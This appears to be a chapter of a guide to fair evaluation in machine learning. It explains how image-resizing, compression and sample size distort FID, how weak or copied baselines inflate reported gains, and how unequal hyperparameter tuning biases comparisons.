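Shrinking an image means replacing several old pixels with one new one. If a row of pixels repeats the pattern black, white, white, black and is shrunk to a quarter of its length, each new pixel stands for two black and two white ones, so it should be grey. But some software averages only the two old pixels nearest the centre of each group, no matter how much it shrinks the image. Both are white, so the whole row turns white. This kind of error, in which fine detail turns into a false pattern, is called aliasing, and the remedy is to widen the averaging filter as the image shrinks.

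Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the FID code commonly used with PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two main deep-learning libraries, did not widen its filter when shrinking images, whereas the image library PIL does. They shrank the same real FFHQ photographs from 1,024 pixels to 299 with different functions and computed the FID between the results, which should have been close to 0. It was 0.64 between two PIL filters, but about 4.3 between PIL's bicubic filter and the PyTorch or TensorFlow function.

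The error is worst when different software resizes the real and the generated images, which can easily happen with downloaded reference statistics. StyleGAN2, a leading GAN of the time, scored 2.98 when PIL resized both the real and the generated faces, but 7.45 when PIL resized the real faces and PyTorch the generated ones. Recent methods on this dataset typically differed by less than 1 point.

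Using the faulty function on both sides mostly hides the problem. StyleGAN2 scored 2.75 this way. But the lower score is not a better measurement, and Parmar and colleagues think discarding detail makes the metric less sensitive to real differences. In some of their tests, the choice of function also changed which method, or which saved version of a model, scored best.

Resizing can also do harm before training. Parmar and colleagues shrank FFHQ to 256 pixels in several ways and trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version. The average FID was 6.21 with PIL's bicubic filter and 5.13 with the PyTorch function. The evaluation code was identical, but the generators had learned different datasets, and the aliased PyTorch version was perhaps easier to imitate. A team could therefore improve its FID by about a point by resizing its training data badly.

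The evaluation step enlarges images of 256 pixels or less to 299, so this kind of aliasing doesn't arise for them. It can still occur with larger images and other feature networks. *Improved Training of Strong Stochastic Flow Maps* (2026), which reports a DINOv2-based distance as well as FID, therefore specifies that it shrinks images to 224 pixels with an antialiased bicubic filter.

### File format

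JPEG saves space by discarding detail that people rarely notice, but this still changes Inception's features. Pernias, Rampas and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Würstchen*, a paper on a text-to-image generator. They did this without using a generator, by slightly altering real photographs and computing their FID.

| Change to the real images | FID on COCO | FID on CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
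| JPEG, quality 95% | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| JPEG, quality 90% | 1.71 | 2.38 |
| JPEG, quality 80% | 6.66 | 6.29 |
| JPEG, quality 70% | 10.47 | 9.16 |
| JPEG, quality 50% | 15.13 | 13.52 |
| Brightness raised by 10% | 0.09 | 0.11 |

CelebA-HQ is a collection of celebrities' faces. For scale, Pernias and colleagues list an FID on COCO of 7.23 for Parti, a very large generator, and 15.1 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Real photographs saved at 70% quality have an FID between those two. Pernias and colleagues had a reason to look for faults in FID, because their own model scored a poor 23.6, but the measurement is simple and Parmar and colleagues had already found the same effect. In their test, 256-pixel FFHQ images saved at quality 75, PIL's default, had an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals. They also found that compression affects small images more than large ones.

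Compression can even improve a generator's score. The photographs in LSUN Churches were stored as JPEGs of quality 75, and a StyleGAN2 trained on them only partly reproduced their compression artefacts. Its images had an FID of 4.00 when saved without loss and 3.48 when saved as JPEGs of quality 87. Many researchers would be glad to report a gain of that size for a new architecture. On FFHQ, whose originals are uncompressed, saving the generated images as JPEGs made the score worse. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers, which any ordinary image file requires, changed FID by less than 0.01.

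### The feature network

The original Inception weights came from TensorFlow, and later packages converted them to PyTorch. The conversions are now close but not identical. *Energy-Guided Flow Matching* (2026) scored the same saved models with torch-fidelity, a PyTorch package, and with the evaluation code released with ADM, a 2021 diffusion model. The torch-fidelity values were 0.02 to 0.06 lower.

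Even an offset this small can matter when scores come from different papers, although the two packages agreed on how the model improved during training. In one of the paper's experiments, adding the proposed method to an existing model improved FID from 2.37 to 2.33. Both scores were computed in the same way, so the offset cancels. If the 2.37 had come from another paper that used the other package, the difference in software alone could have accounted for the gain.

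### The number of images

FID computed from a limited number of images is too high on average, as the comparison of FID with KID showed. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the size of this error depends on the generator, so using the same number of images for every generator isn't enough to make the comparison fair.

Their argument needs only a short expansion. Write *I* for a true average over everything the generator can produce, such as the mean of a feature, and *I* + *ξ* for its estimate from *N* images. FID is a smooth function *G* of such averages, so

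*G*(*I* + *ξ*) ≈ *G*(*I*) + *ξG*′(*I*) + ½*ξ*²*G*″(*I*)

Over many repetitions *ξ* averages zero, so the middle term disappears. But *ξ*² averages *C*/*N*, where *C* is the variance of the quantity being averaged. This leaves

average FID at *N* images ≈ true FID + *K*/*N*, with *K* = ½*CG*″(*I*)

Since *C* describes the generator's output, *K* differs between generators. For the part of FID that compares means, the excess is exactly the total variance of the generated features divided by *N*, so it is larger for a generator with more varied output.

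Suppose generator A has a true FID of 4.00 and *K* = 30,000, while B has a true FID of 4.10 and *K* = 22,000 (the figures are invented). Their expected scores are:

| Generated images | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.00 | 6.30 |
| 50,000 | 4.60 | 4.54 |
| 100,000 | 4.30 | 4.32 |
| No limit | 4.00 | 4.10 |

A is the better generator, but B wins at both of the usual sample sizes. The order changes at 80,000 images.

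Chong and Forsyth observed such a reversal between two independently trained GANs of identical architecture. One had the better FID at some sample sizes, and the other did at the rest. For several well-known generators, FID rose almost linearly with 1/*N*. The slopes differed widely, but those generators had been trained on different datasets. Their conclusion that no comparison at a fixed number of images is reliable is too strong, because the bias can reverse a ranking only when the true gap is smaller than the difference between the two models' biases. In *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026), the total bias of one ImageNet generator at 50,000 images was about 0.57, so a lead of 2 points over a similar model is probably safe, but a lead of 0.1 is not.

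The straight line also suggests a correction. Chong and Forsyth generate 50,000 images, compute FID on 15 subsets ranging from 5,000 images to all of them, fit a line against 1/*N*, and read off its value where 1/*N* is zero. They couldn't check that value directly, but the same line accurately predicted the FID at 100,000 images. In *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens*, this kind of correction lowers an FID from 5.20 to 4.63. The Inception Score has a similar bias in the opposite direction and comes out too low when computed on few images.

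The choice of class labels also affects FID. ImageNet generators make an image of a requested class, and a team can either draw 50,000 labels at random or request exactly 50 images of each of the 1,000 classes. With random labels, the count per class varies by about 7 either way, which raises FID even though the generator didn't cause the variation. *AlphaFlow* (2025) reports that balanced labels lower FID by up to 10% while hardly changing a distance based on DINOv2. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* reports an effect of 0.11 points on ImageNet. That is about 2% of an FID of 5 but 8% of an FID of 1.4, so the choice matters most among the best models, where the leads are smallest.

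*Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) uses balanced labels and says that this may improve its score by 0.1. Many earlier papers don't state how they chose labels, so its table uses scores from balanced labels where a paper provides them and the original scores elsewhere.

### What to fix and what to publish

The ADM code and torch-fidelity are the standard packages for ImageNet in 2026. *No Channels Left Behind* (2026), Saied and Fleuret's *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) and *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) all use the ADM code, which is usually run with the reference statistics supplied alongside it. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* uses torch-fidelity, and *Improved Training of Strong Stochastic Flow Maps* gets the same features through another library, torchmetrics. A third package, Parmar and colleagues' clean-fid, resizes images correctly and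 includes statistics for common datasets. It is a good choice for images larger than 299 pixels, provided the team also uses it to rescore the methods it compares with.

Naming the evaluation package doesn't fully specify how a score was computed. Saied and Fleuret draw labels at random and *Adversarial Flow Models* balances them, although both use the ADM code. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026), which also follows the ADM protocol, tries 51 guidance settings for every model and reports the best FID, while *No Channels Left Behind* fixes guidance at 1.5 for its standard evaluation. Reporting the best of 51 settings is fair within that paper's own table, because the competing models get the same search, but the resulting scores aren't comparable with scores from a single fixed setting.

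Papers on diffusion models also need to report the sampling procedure, which turns noise into an image. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* rescored a public CIFAR-10 model whose published FID was 9.56. With a different sampling procedure, which ran the network 99 times per image instead of 50, the same weights scored 6.59.

A paper should therefore publish at least:

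- the evaluation package and its version, including the feature network;
- the reference statistics as a file, with the number of real images behind them and the split they came from;
- the number of generated images, how the team chose their labels, and the sampling settings;
- every crop, resize and file format, for both the training data and the generated images.

*Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* comes close to this. It gives the source of every statistics file and the number of images used for any that had to be rebuilt. It also discloses that its main scores are the lowest of three sampling runs. This convention comes from earlier work and makes the scores slightly flattering.

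The safest way to compare methods is to run all their images through one copy of the code. If a team has to copy a published score, it can first download that method's public model and try to reproduce the number. A quicker check catches many of the errors above. The team saves the real reference images in the format used for the generated ones, runs them through the evaluation code, and compares them with the downloaded statistics. The FID should be almost zero. If it is 4, the resizing is probably wrong, and the team should not report any generator's score from that code until the problem is fixed.

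## Choosing the baselines and obtaining their scores

Scoring every method with one copy of the evaluation code makes the scores comparable, but a table can still mislead if it omits a strong method or if a baseline was run badly. A team has to choose which existing methods to include, then find or produce a score for each.

### Which baselines to include

Most comparisons need the strongest known method, the simplest method that makes sense for the task, and the method that the new one modifies.

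A new method sets a record only if it beats the strongest known method, which may belong to a different family. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, re-examined neural recommender systems, which suggest films, articles or products to users. They warn that comparing new neural methods only with older neural ones lets weak baselines spread, because a method that beats a weak baseline can become the next paper's baseline. For example, several papers had used neural collaborative filtering as their state-of-the-art baseline, but simple methods beat it on one of the two datasets it was originally tested on, and a linear method published years earlier beat it on the other.

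The simplest sensible method's score shows how much of the task is easy. In forecasting, this method is often the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, so next Monday's forecast is last Monday's value. *Time Series as Language* (2026) gives each method's error as a multiple of the seasonal naive error. On one set of short-range forecasts, the neural network Crossformer scored 4.68 and the newer pretrained model Chronos-2 scored 0.58. A table with only those two models would show an eightfold reduction in error, but Chronos-2's error is only 42% lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast, which needs no training.

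Simple baselines need scores on every metric in the table. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) compares eight pretrained forecasters with four classical methods. On its air-quality data, the seasonal naive forecast and a plain moving average both beat five of the eight on root-mean-square error, which penalises large errors heavily. On percentage error, all eight pretrained models beat all four classical methods. Toto, one of the eight, came last of the twelve on root-mean-square error and first on a metric that scores the whole predicted range of outcomes.

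Predicting a constant can also be a surprisingly strong baseline. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (Hayler, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) studied prediction from databases of linked tables, such as customers and their orders. One of its baselines predicts a constant for each entity, such as a customer, computed from that entity's past. This baseline beat each of two neural networks built for such databases, RelGNN and RelGT, on four of 21 tasks.

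It is safer to try several simple methods and compare with the best of them. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (Lafrance, 2026) describes an early version of a benchmark in which a new classification pipeline beat an untuned linear classifier by 41 points on three audio datasets. These large gains disappeared when Lafrance added a tuned XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, using the same input features. This kind of check is easy for someone who has the data and code, but much harder for a reader.

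When a paper claims that changing an existing method improved results, the natural control is the existing method. RelGNN and RelGT both change the architecture of an earlier graph network. According to Hayler and colleagues, both papers tuned their own networks but compared them with published scores for the untuned earlier network. The earlier network could have been tuned too, since it uses the same data pipeline. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the architecture and how much from tuning.

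### Copying, rerunning and retuning

A team can copy a baseline's score from a paper, rerun the published code, or search for good settings again.

| Source of the score | Cost | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Copy it from a paper | Almost nothing | Different data, rules or metric code; a poorly tuned run in the source |
| Rerun published code | Computing time, and often repairs to the code | Missing or faulty code; settings chosen for other data |
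| Retune the method | Roughly one training run per setting tried | A search too small for the method |

The advantage of copying a published score is that it may reflect tuning by the method's inventors that an outsider wouldn't do. Copying may also be the only option when a baseline can't be reproduced. For the recommender study, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues looked for code and data for 18 papers from four leading conferences, wrote to the authors where either was missing, and waited 30 days. They could reproduce only seven of the papers.

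Rerunning a method can make it look worse than it is. Hayler and colleagues reran several methods and summarised the results as Elo ratings, which are computed from pairwise wins. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of about 91%. RelGNN fell from 1949 with its originally published scores to 1503 in the rerun. RelGT fell from 1806 to 1605, while the older GraphSAGE rose slightly, from 1691 to 1714.

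These drops don't show that the published scores were wrong. The RelGNN release included trained models but no training scripts, so Hayler and colleagues had to rewrite the training code. They also tried at most ten settings per task, whereas the settings in the released models imply a grid of more than 25,000 combinations. Public requests to explain how those settings were chosen were still unresolved when the study appeared. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that their small search and rewritten code may both have lowered RelGNN's scores. They also declare a conflict of interest, because their own method ranks first among the models tuned under their standard procedure.

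A rerun may also contain an ordinary bug, so a baseline that performs at chance level is always worth investigating. In a newer version of the same benchmark, the published ROC AUC for LightGBM, another tree-based method, was 50%. ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Hayler and colleagues found that the code had given LightGBM only missing values at test time.

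Retuning is usually the fairest option, but it takes the most compute. Trying nine settings of RelGT took over 40 hours on one task, while a tuned LightGBM finished the same task in under 30 seconds. Retuning can also reverse a result. In *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*, Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026) gave different layers of an image classifier different learning rates. On one network, ConvNeXt, this method scored 3.4 points above an untuned control after long training, but 2.4 points below a control that they had tuned and trained with a different optimizer.

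### When a copied score no longer fits

Hayler and colleagues say that copying baseline scores is common in relational learning, and admit they did it in a recent paper. They give two examples of how it goes wrong on RelBench, the field's main benchmark.

Scores aren't comparable if they were obtained under different rules about what data the model can see, even if each rule is reasonable. RelBench, for example, freezes each database at a fixed date, and the model has to predict what happens afterwards. Some teams used their own code to load the data and let the model see everything recorded up to the moment of each prediction. For six of the seven databases this makes no difference, because every prediction has the same date as the freeze. For the seventh, a motor-racing database, the test predictions span three to six years, so under the looser rule a model can see years of additional results.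 Applying RelBench's rule to the same model cut its ROC AUC by more than ten points on two tasks and raised its error by more than 40% on a third.

In the other example, the maintainers of RelBench corrected a task in early 2026 because information from the future had leaked into its data. The affected methods then scored two to six points lower than their papers had reported. Copying the old scores here hurts the new method, because a team that runs its own method on the corrected task could lose to a baseline that is actually worse. The correction changed only one of the 21 tasks, so it has little effect on an overall average.

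Copied baseline scores are more misleading when a search uses them to select its winners. Vysyaraju and colleagues used a language model to write new training recipes for 25 image classifiers, and measured each gain against the accuracy stored for that classifier in a public collection. For the four classifiers the search selected, the apparent gain was 9.0 points. When they retrained the original versions of these four, the accuracies were 12.8 points higher than the stored ones, which put the new recipes 3.9 points behind. For 13 classifiers the search hadn't selected, stored and retrained accuracies differed by only 1.4 points on average.

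Picking the largest gains also picks out the faulty baselines, because any new recipe looks good against a classifier whose stored accuracy is too low. Although the stored scores weren't especially bad overall, they tended to be further off where the apparent gain was larger, which fits this explanation.

Vysyaraju and colleagues fitted a line to 19 classifiers that they retrained. In percentage points, it is

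gain over retrained control ≈ 0.214 × gain over stored score − 1.9

They summarise this by saying that about a fifth of a gain survives retraining, but that leaves out the constant. For an apparent gain of 9.0 points, the fitted line gives 0.214 × 9.0 − 1.9 ≈ 0, so on average none of it survives. The fit is also loose (a correlation of 0.43) and comes from a single collection of models, so using the formula to correct gains elsewhere would be unwise. Retraining the few baselines behind a headline result is safer.

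### Baselines with better published scores

Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, measured how often papers report a baseline score lower than one already published. Graph learning makes predictions about linked items, such as papers that cite one another or atoms in a molecule. Ritzert used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers, and compared each with other papers' results for the same method and dataset. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly lower than a score another paper had already reported.

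That figure sounds worse than it is, because a single low score is enough for a paper to be counted. Of the individual results, 16.8% were significantly below an earlier published score. If low scores were scattered at random at that rate, a paper with six comparable results would have a 67% chance of containing at least one.

The size of the shortfall matters more. Suppose a paper reports 80% for a baseline, another paper had already reported 86% for it, and the record is 90%. Using the better score would close 60% of the gap to the record. In 38.5% of the cases where a better score was available, using it would have closed at least half the gap. On one peptide dataset, a simple graph network holds the record after other researchers tuned it better. The benchmark's original paper had reported a much lower score for it, which made the gains of newer transformer models look larger than they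 were.

Some of the gaps are probably not real. Ritzert matches methods by name, but two papers may use the same name for slightly different networks, and some results may come from different evaluation rules. When neither paper gives a standard deviation, the analysis counts any difference as significant. It also compares against the best of many published scores, which will sometimes be partly due to luck. Copying errors are a smaller worry, because a manual check of ten papers found that 99.2% of the extracted results were correct.

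The corpus doesn't show whether authors copied an old score or ran the baseline badly. Either way, a literature search would have revealed the problem. A team whose rerun falls well short of a published score should find out why before using the rerun's score. Copying the highest published score instead would bring back the problems of copied scores and might favour the baseline.

Ritzert also compared graph methods with the multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network that ignores the links. In 57.3% of the papers that use a small dataset called Cornell, every reported graph method scores below the best published result for this network. Some of those papers predate that result and couldn't have included it, but the researchers could have tuned a plain network themselves and might have discovered that the dataset hardly tests the use of links.

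### Recommender systems and the missing neighbours

For the seven papers that they could reproduce, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues kept the original data and evaluation procedure and added simple methods. One recommends the most popular items to everybody. Another, item-based nearest neighbours, recommends items whose users overlap with those of items a person already likes. If each item has a list of its users, the similarity between items *i* and *j* is

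*s* = (users in common) / (√(users of *i*) × √(users of *j*) + *h*)

The hyperparameter *h* reduces the similarity of items with few users. Suppose two films have one viewer each, and it is the same person. With *h* = 0, their similarity is 1, the highest possible value, while two films with 100 viewers each and 80 in common get only 0.8. With *h* = 10, the first pair drops to 0.09 and the second to 0.73, which is a more sensible ranking because the second pair's similarity is based on far more viewers.

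One of the seven papers had compared its neural method, CMN, with nearest neighbours but had left out *h*. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned *h* and the other settings, trying 35 combinations for each simple method on each dataset. CMN was then not the best method on any of its three datasets. One test measured how often a method's top five suggestions included an item that the user had actually chosen. On a dataset of scientific articles, the best simple method succeeded 82.3% of the time and CMN 80.7%. On a dataset of product reviews, recommending the most popular items to everyone succeeded 54.3% of the time and CMN 42.0%.

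Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods, by margins ranging from a point or two to very large. In a test with lists of 50 scientific articles, one neural method found 5% of the articles that users wanted, while nearest neighbours based on the articles' content found 21%.

Another neural method, SpectralCF, beat every simple method by a wide margin on a set of film ratings when Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues used its published training and test sets. But the distribution of film popularity in that test set was unlikely to have come from a random split. When they split the data randomly themselves, as the original paper described, SpectralCF did about as well as recommending the most popular films. They asked SpectralCF's authors about the test set but got no explanation.

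The remaining method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10% to 20% on every dataset. It also beat SLIM, a well-tuned linear method from 2011, by up to 5%. But on one of the main measures of ranking quality, the two scored almost the same on a set of Netflix ratings (0.3756 against 0.3745). The improvement over SLIM is real but modest, and it depends partly on the metric.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the simple methods but generally ran the neural ones with their published settings. This was reasonable because the original papers had reported those settings as the best for the same data. For SpectralCF, they searched for better settings because its paper gave only one set for all datasets. The 11 papers that they couldn't reproduce leave a bigger gap, because nobody knows how those methods would have done. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress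 in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), reached the same conclusion for 11 of 12 reproducible methods.

### Speed claims in physics simulation

A speed comparison needs one more precaution, because most programs can run faster if the user accepts a worse answer. Physicists simulate fluids by solving partial differential equations, usually on a grid of points. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to replace these solvers, often on data from a very accurate solver, and then reported the network's speedup over that solver.

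Suppose a numerical solver takes 100 seconds and has an error of 0.05%, while a neural network takes 1 second and has an error of 4% (the figures are invented). The network looks 100 times faster. With a grid eight times coarser in both directions and time steps eight times longer, the solver does 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 times less work and finishes in about 0.2 seconds. For many common solvers, the error grows with the square of the spacing, so here it rises 64-fold to 3.2%. The solver is now about five times faster than the network and slightly more accurate.

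In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim propose two rules for comparing a machine-learning method fairly with a standard solver. Researchers should compare the two at equal accuracy or equal running time, and they should choose a standard solver that is efficient for the equation. The second rule requires expert knowledge, since a good solver for one equation may be thousands of times too slow for another.

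McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles on fluid-related equations that claimed to beat a standard solver, and judged that 60 (79%) broke at least one rule for fair comparison. Another two were doubtful. The 14 fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

They also repeated ten of the comparisons with better baselines, and in seven the standard solver beat the neural network. The most-cited of the 76 articles had claimed a speedup of up to 1,000 times, which fell to seven times against a better baseline. Another had claimed that its network was up to 80 times faster, but the network was slightly slower than a better solver. Dresdner and colleagues had found much the same on different hardware.

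Seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles about one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, and standard solvers may have less of an advantage on harder problems. The verdicts on efficiency also rely on their expertise, although they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. The 79% is better evidence, because it comes from a systematic search and they publish a reason for each verdict. Even a fairly measured speedup leaves out the time needed to produce training data and train the network, so it matters only to someone who will run the network many times.

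Research on language models that write fast code for graphics processors produces the same kind of inflated claim. In *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026), one generated program ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft but only 2.03 times as fast as the version the search started from.

### The same language model before training

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that earn a reward. The obvious baseline is the same model before this training, but its reported score can be too low even though the team already has the model. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that claimed to improve models' reasoning in this way. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was well below its official score or the score from a standardised evaluation. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower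 than the starting model did when evaluated properly.

A language model's score depends on details such as the prompt, the length limit and how the scoring software finds the final answer. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems but puts the answer where the software looks for it in only 45 of those, so it scores 45. Training may then teach it to present every answer correctly, raising its score to 60 without it solving any more problems. A better prompt would have had the same effect with almost no effort. Such gains could help explain a strange result in one of the seven papers, in which a model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test when trained with random rewards, compared with 28.8 points when trained with correct ones.

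However, Chandak and colleagues compared the papers' scores with scores published elsewhere instead of rerunning the models, so their check has some of the weaknesses of copying baseline scores. For example, some official scores came from prompts that included worked examples, while some of the trained models were given none, and Chandak and colleagues concede that this isn't entirely fair. Their evidence casts doubt on the size of the reported gains, but it doesn't show that the training taught the models nothing. To settle that, a team would have to check that the starting model reaches its official score, then run the model before and after training with the same prompt and software.

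### Steering a model or simply asking it

Sometimes the missing baseline is so simple that it hardly seems like a method. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, with only a few active at once. Some features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts, such as baseball. Researchers can force a feature to be active while the model writes, which may steer the text towards that concept. A simple baseline for this kind of steering is to ask the model to write about baseball.

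*AxBench* (2025) compared such methods on one benchmark. Another language model rates each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A text rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the final score zero, so a method can't score well by inserting the concept into incoherent text. Sparse autoencoders scored below several simple baselines, and prompting did best by a large margin.

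Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark ran sparse autoencoders badly because it relied on existing descriptions of each feature's meaning, written by language models, and used the same strength for every feature. They instead matched features to the topic tags that people had given to posts on question-and-answer websites, and chose a strength for each feature separately. With these changes, sparse autoencoders performed almost as well as LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of added weights, but still worse than prompting.

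The near-tie with LoRA is weaker evidence than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only a small set of features, chosen partly because they seemed able to steer the model, but took LoRA's score from the original benchmark. The two methods may therefore have been tested on concepts of unequal difficulty. Jørgensen and Hansen did test prompting on the same concepts, so that comparison is more reliable.

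They also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train language models to follow instructions. For someone who just wants text about baseball, that training is a good reason to use a prompt. The objection is stronger if the aim is to find out whether a feature controls a concept inside the model, since a prompt can produce the right text without showing whether the feature does.

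## Tuning every method with equal effort

Even with the right baselines and the right scoring code, a team can make the baselines look weak by trying one setting for each of them and forty for the new method. Each extra setting gives the new method another chance at a good result, because the team reports only the best one.

### Why more tries give a better best score

Suppose a method's accuracy varies between settings along a bell curve with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 1 point. A single random setting scores 90% on average. With ten random settings, the best one falls below 90% only if all ten do, which happens once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times. In general, if *F*(*x*) is the chance that one try scores at most *x*, then the chance that the best of *k* tries scores at most *x* is *F*(*x*) multiplied by itself *k* times. For a bell curve this gives:

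| Tries | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91.5% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 92.5% |

The method is the same in every row. The first nine extra tries add 1.54 standard deviations to the expected best score, and the next ninety add only 0.97, so unequal budgets distort a comparison most when one side gets very few tries. In the invented table of cat-and-dog classifiers, the new method had 40 tries, the baseline had one, and the new method led by 1.6 points. On average, the best of 40 tries is 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the two methods were equally good, a standard deviation of 0.74 points between settings would be enough to produce that lead.

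Real tuning scores rarely follow a bell curve, because they have a ceiling and some settings fail completely, as the learning rate of 0.3 did in the one-weight network. The best score still rises with the number of tries.

Tuning can raise a method's score by finding better settings or by luck. If some settings really are better, tuning has improved the method, and the comparison is unfair only because the baseline didn't get the same tuning. If the settings are equally good and the scores differ by luck, the gain will disappear when someone repeats the run. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) warns about this when an algorithm's best result over several hyperparameter values beats a baseline.

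Tuning on validation data and reporting a test score removes much of this second effect. Suppose 40 settings are equally good, and the random choice of validation photographs shifts each score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best validation score will be about 1.1 points too high on average, but the chosen setting's test score will not be biased. If a team tunes on the test data instead, its published score will be too high by the same 1.1 points on average.

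### The expected best of *k* tries

Most papers report only the best score from a search. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed publishing a curve that gives the expected best validation score for each number of tries, up to the number the team ran. The curve needs no extra training because it uses scores the team already has.

Suppose a team tries *B* settings at random and sorts the scores from lowest to highest, *v*₁ to *v*_B. Nobody knows the true *F*, but the share of scores at or below *v*ᵢ is *i*/*B*, which can stand in for it. The chance that the best of *k* tries is at most *v*ᵢ is then (*i*/*B*)^*k*. Subtracting the same expression for the next score down gives the chance that the best is exactly *v*ᵢ, so

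expected best of *k* = sum over *i* of *v*ᵢ × [(*i*/*B*)^*k* − ((*i* − 1)/*B*)^*k*]

In an invented example, a steady method scored 70, 71, 72 and 73, and a sensitive one scored 50, 60, 70 and 80. For two tries, the weights on the four scores are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, which gives an expected best score of 72.1 for the steady method and 71.3 for the sensitive one. For three tries, the expected best scores are 72.4 and 74.4. By this estimate, the steady method is the better choice with two tries and the sensitive one is better with three.

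Dodge and colleagues found this kind of crossover when sorting film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about ten tries, and the network did beyond that. A conventional table would have contained only the best accuracies, 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network.

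Dodge and colleagues also used the curves to estimate how much tuning had gone into published scores. For BiDAF, a question-answering network, the expected best score reached the published one only after about 55 tries, or 18 days on one graphics processor. The original paper didn't mention such a search. In another paper, the new model needed 20 tries to match its published accuracy and a word-overlap baseline needed two, which suggests that the baseline had received less tuning. These estimates depend on the search ranges that Dodge and colleagues chose, since the original papers, like most at the time, hadn't published theirs. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of tries and 8% the search ranges.

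*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee et al., 2020) proved that the formula gives too low a value on average whenever *k* is above 1 and the scores vary. The formula treats each try as a draw from the full list of scores, so the same score can come up twice. With four scores and four tries, the draws miss the top score (3/4)⁴ = 32% of the time.

Their repair is to average the best score over every possible group of *k* different scores. The weight on *v*ᵢ becomes the number of such groups in which *v*ᵢ is the highest, divided by the number of all groups:

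C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(*B*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Four scores form six pairs. The top score is the higher one in three of them, the next in two and the third in one. The expected best of two tries is now 72.3 for the steady method and 73.3 for the sensitive one, so the repair reverses the ranking.

Tang and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations based on real tuning results. With 25 scores per model, the original formula wrongly ranked a plain network above an LSTM at 20 to 25 tries. They also tested confidence intervals made by resampling the list of scores, which a well-known comparison of GANs had used for its budget curves. With 50 scores, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by 20 tries.

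In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) accepted that their original estimate was biased but still defended it. When *k* equals *B*, the repaired estimate is the highest score observed, which varies a lot from one search to the next. In simulated searches of 30 tries, the original had the lower average squared error. They then drew small searches from 100 real runs of two text classifiers, and the repaired estimate picked the wrong classifier more often. That test covered only one pair of models and only the case where *k* equals *B*, where the repaired estimate is noisiest.

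With 100 scores per model, the curves from both formulas looked much the same. A team can therefore avoid most of the problem by running many more tries than the largest budget it wants to describe. Both formulas require settings drawn independently at random, so neither applies directly to a search where each try depends on earlier results.

### What to make equal

Giving each method the same number of tries is the simplest rule, but one try can take far longer than another. In the film-review comparison, the network took 39 seconds to train on a GPU, while logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on a CPU. All 50 tries of logistic regression took 78 seconds, as long as two tries of the network.

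Giving each method equal computing time corrects for that difference, but it favours methods that learn quickly or have efficient code. It can also change which settings perform best, because a large model with a low learning rate may do poorly after three hours but be the best after three days.

Using the same search range for every method is often unfair. The optimizers Lion and AdamW both use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In one large comparison, the best value was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared range that stopped at 0.2 would have excluded Lion's best value. Giving each method its own range, and widening it if the best value lies at the edge, is better. A method in common use may still have an advantage, because other people have already narrowed its range through years of experience.

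Teams sometimes run every method on its default settings. This is informative for users who don't intend to tune. But default settings come from earlier tuning on other data, so they may suit the new data better for one method than another.

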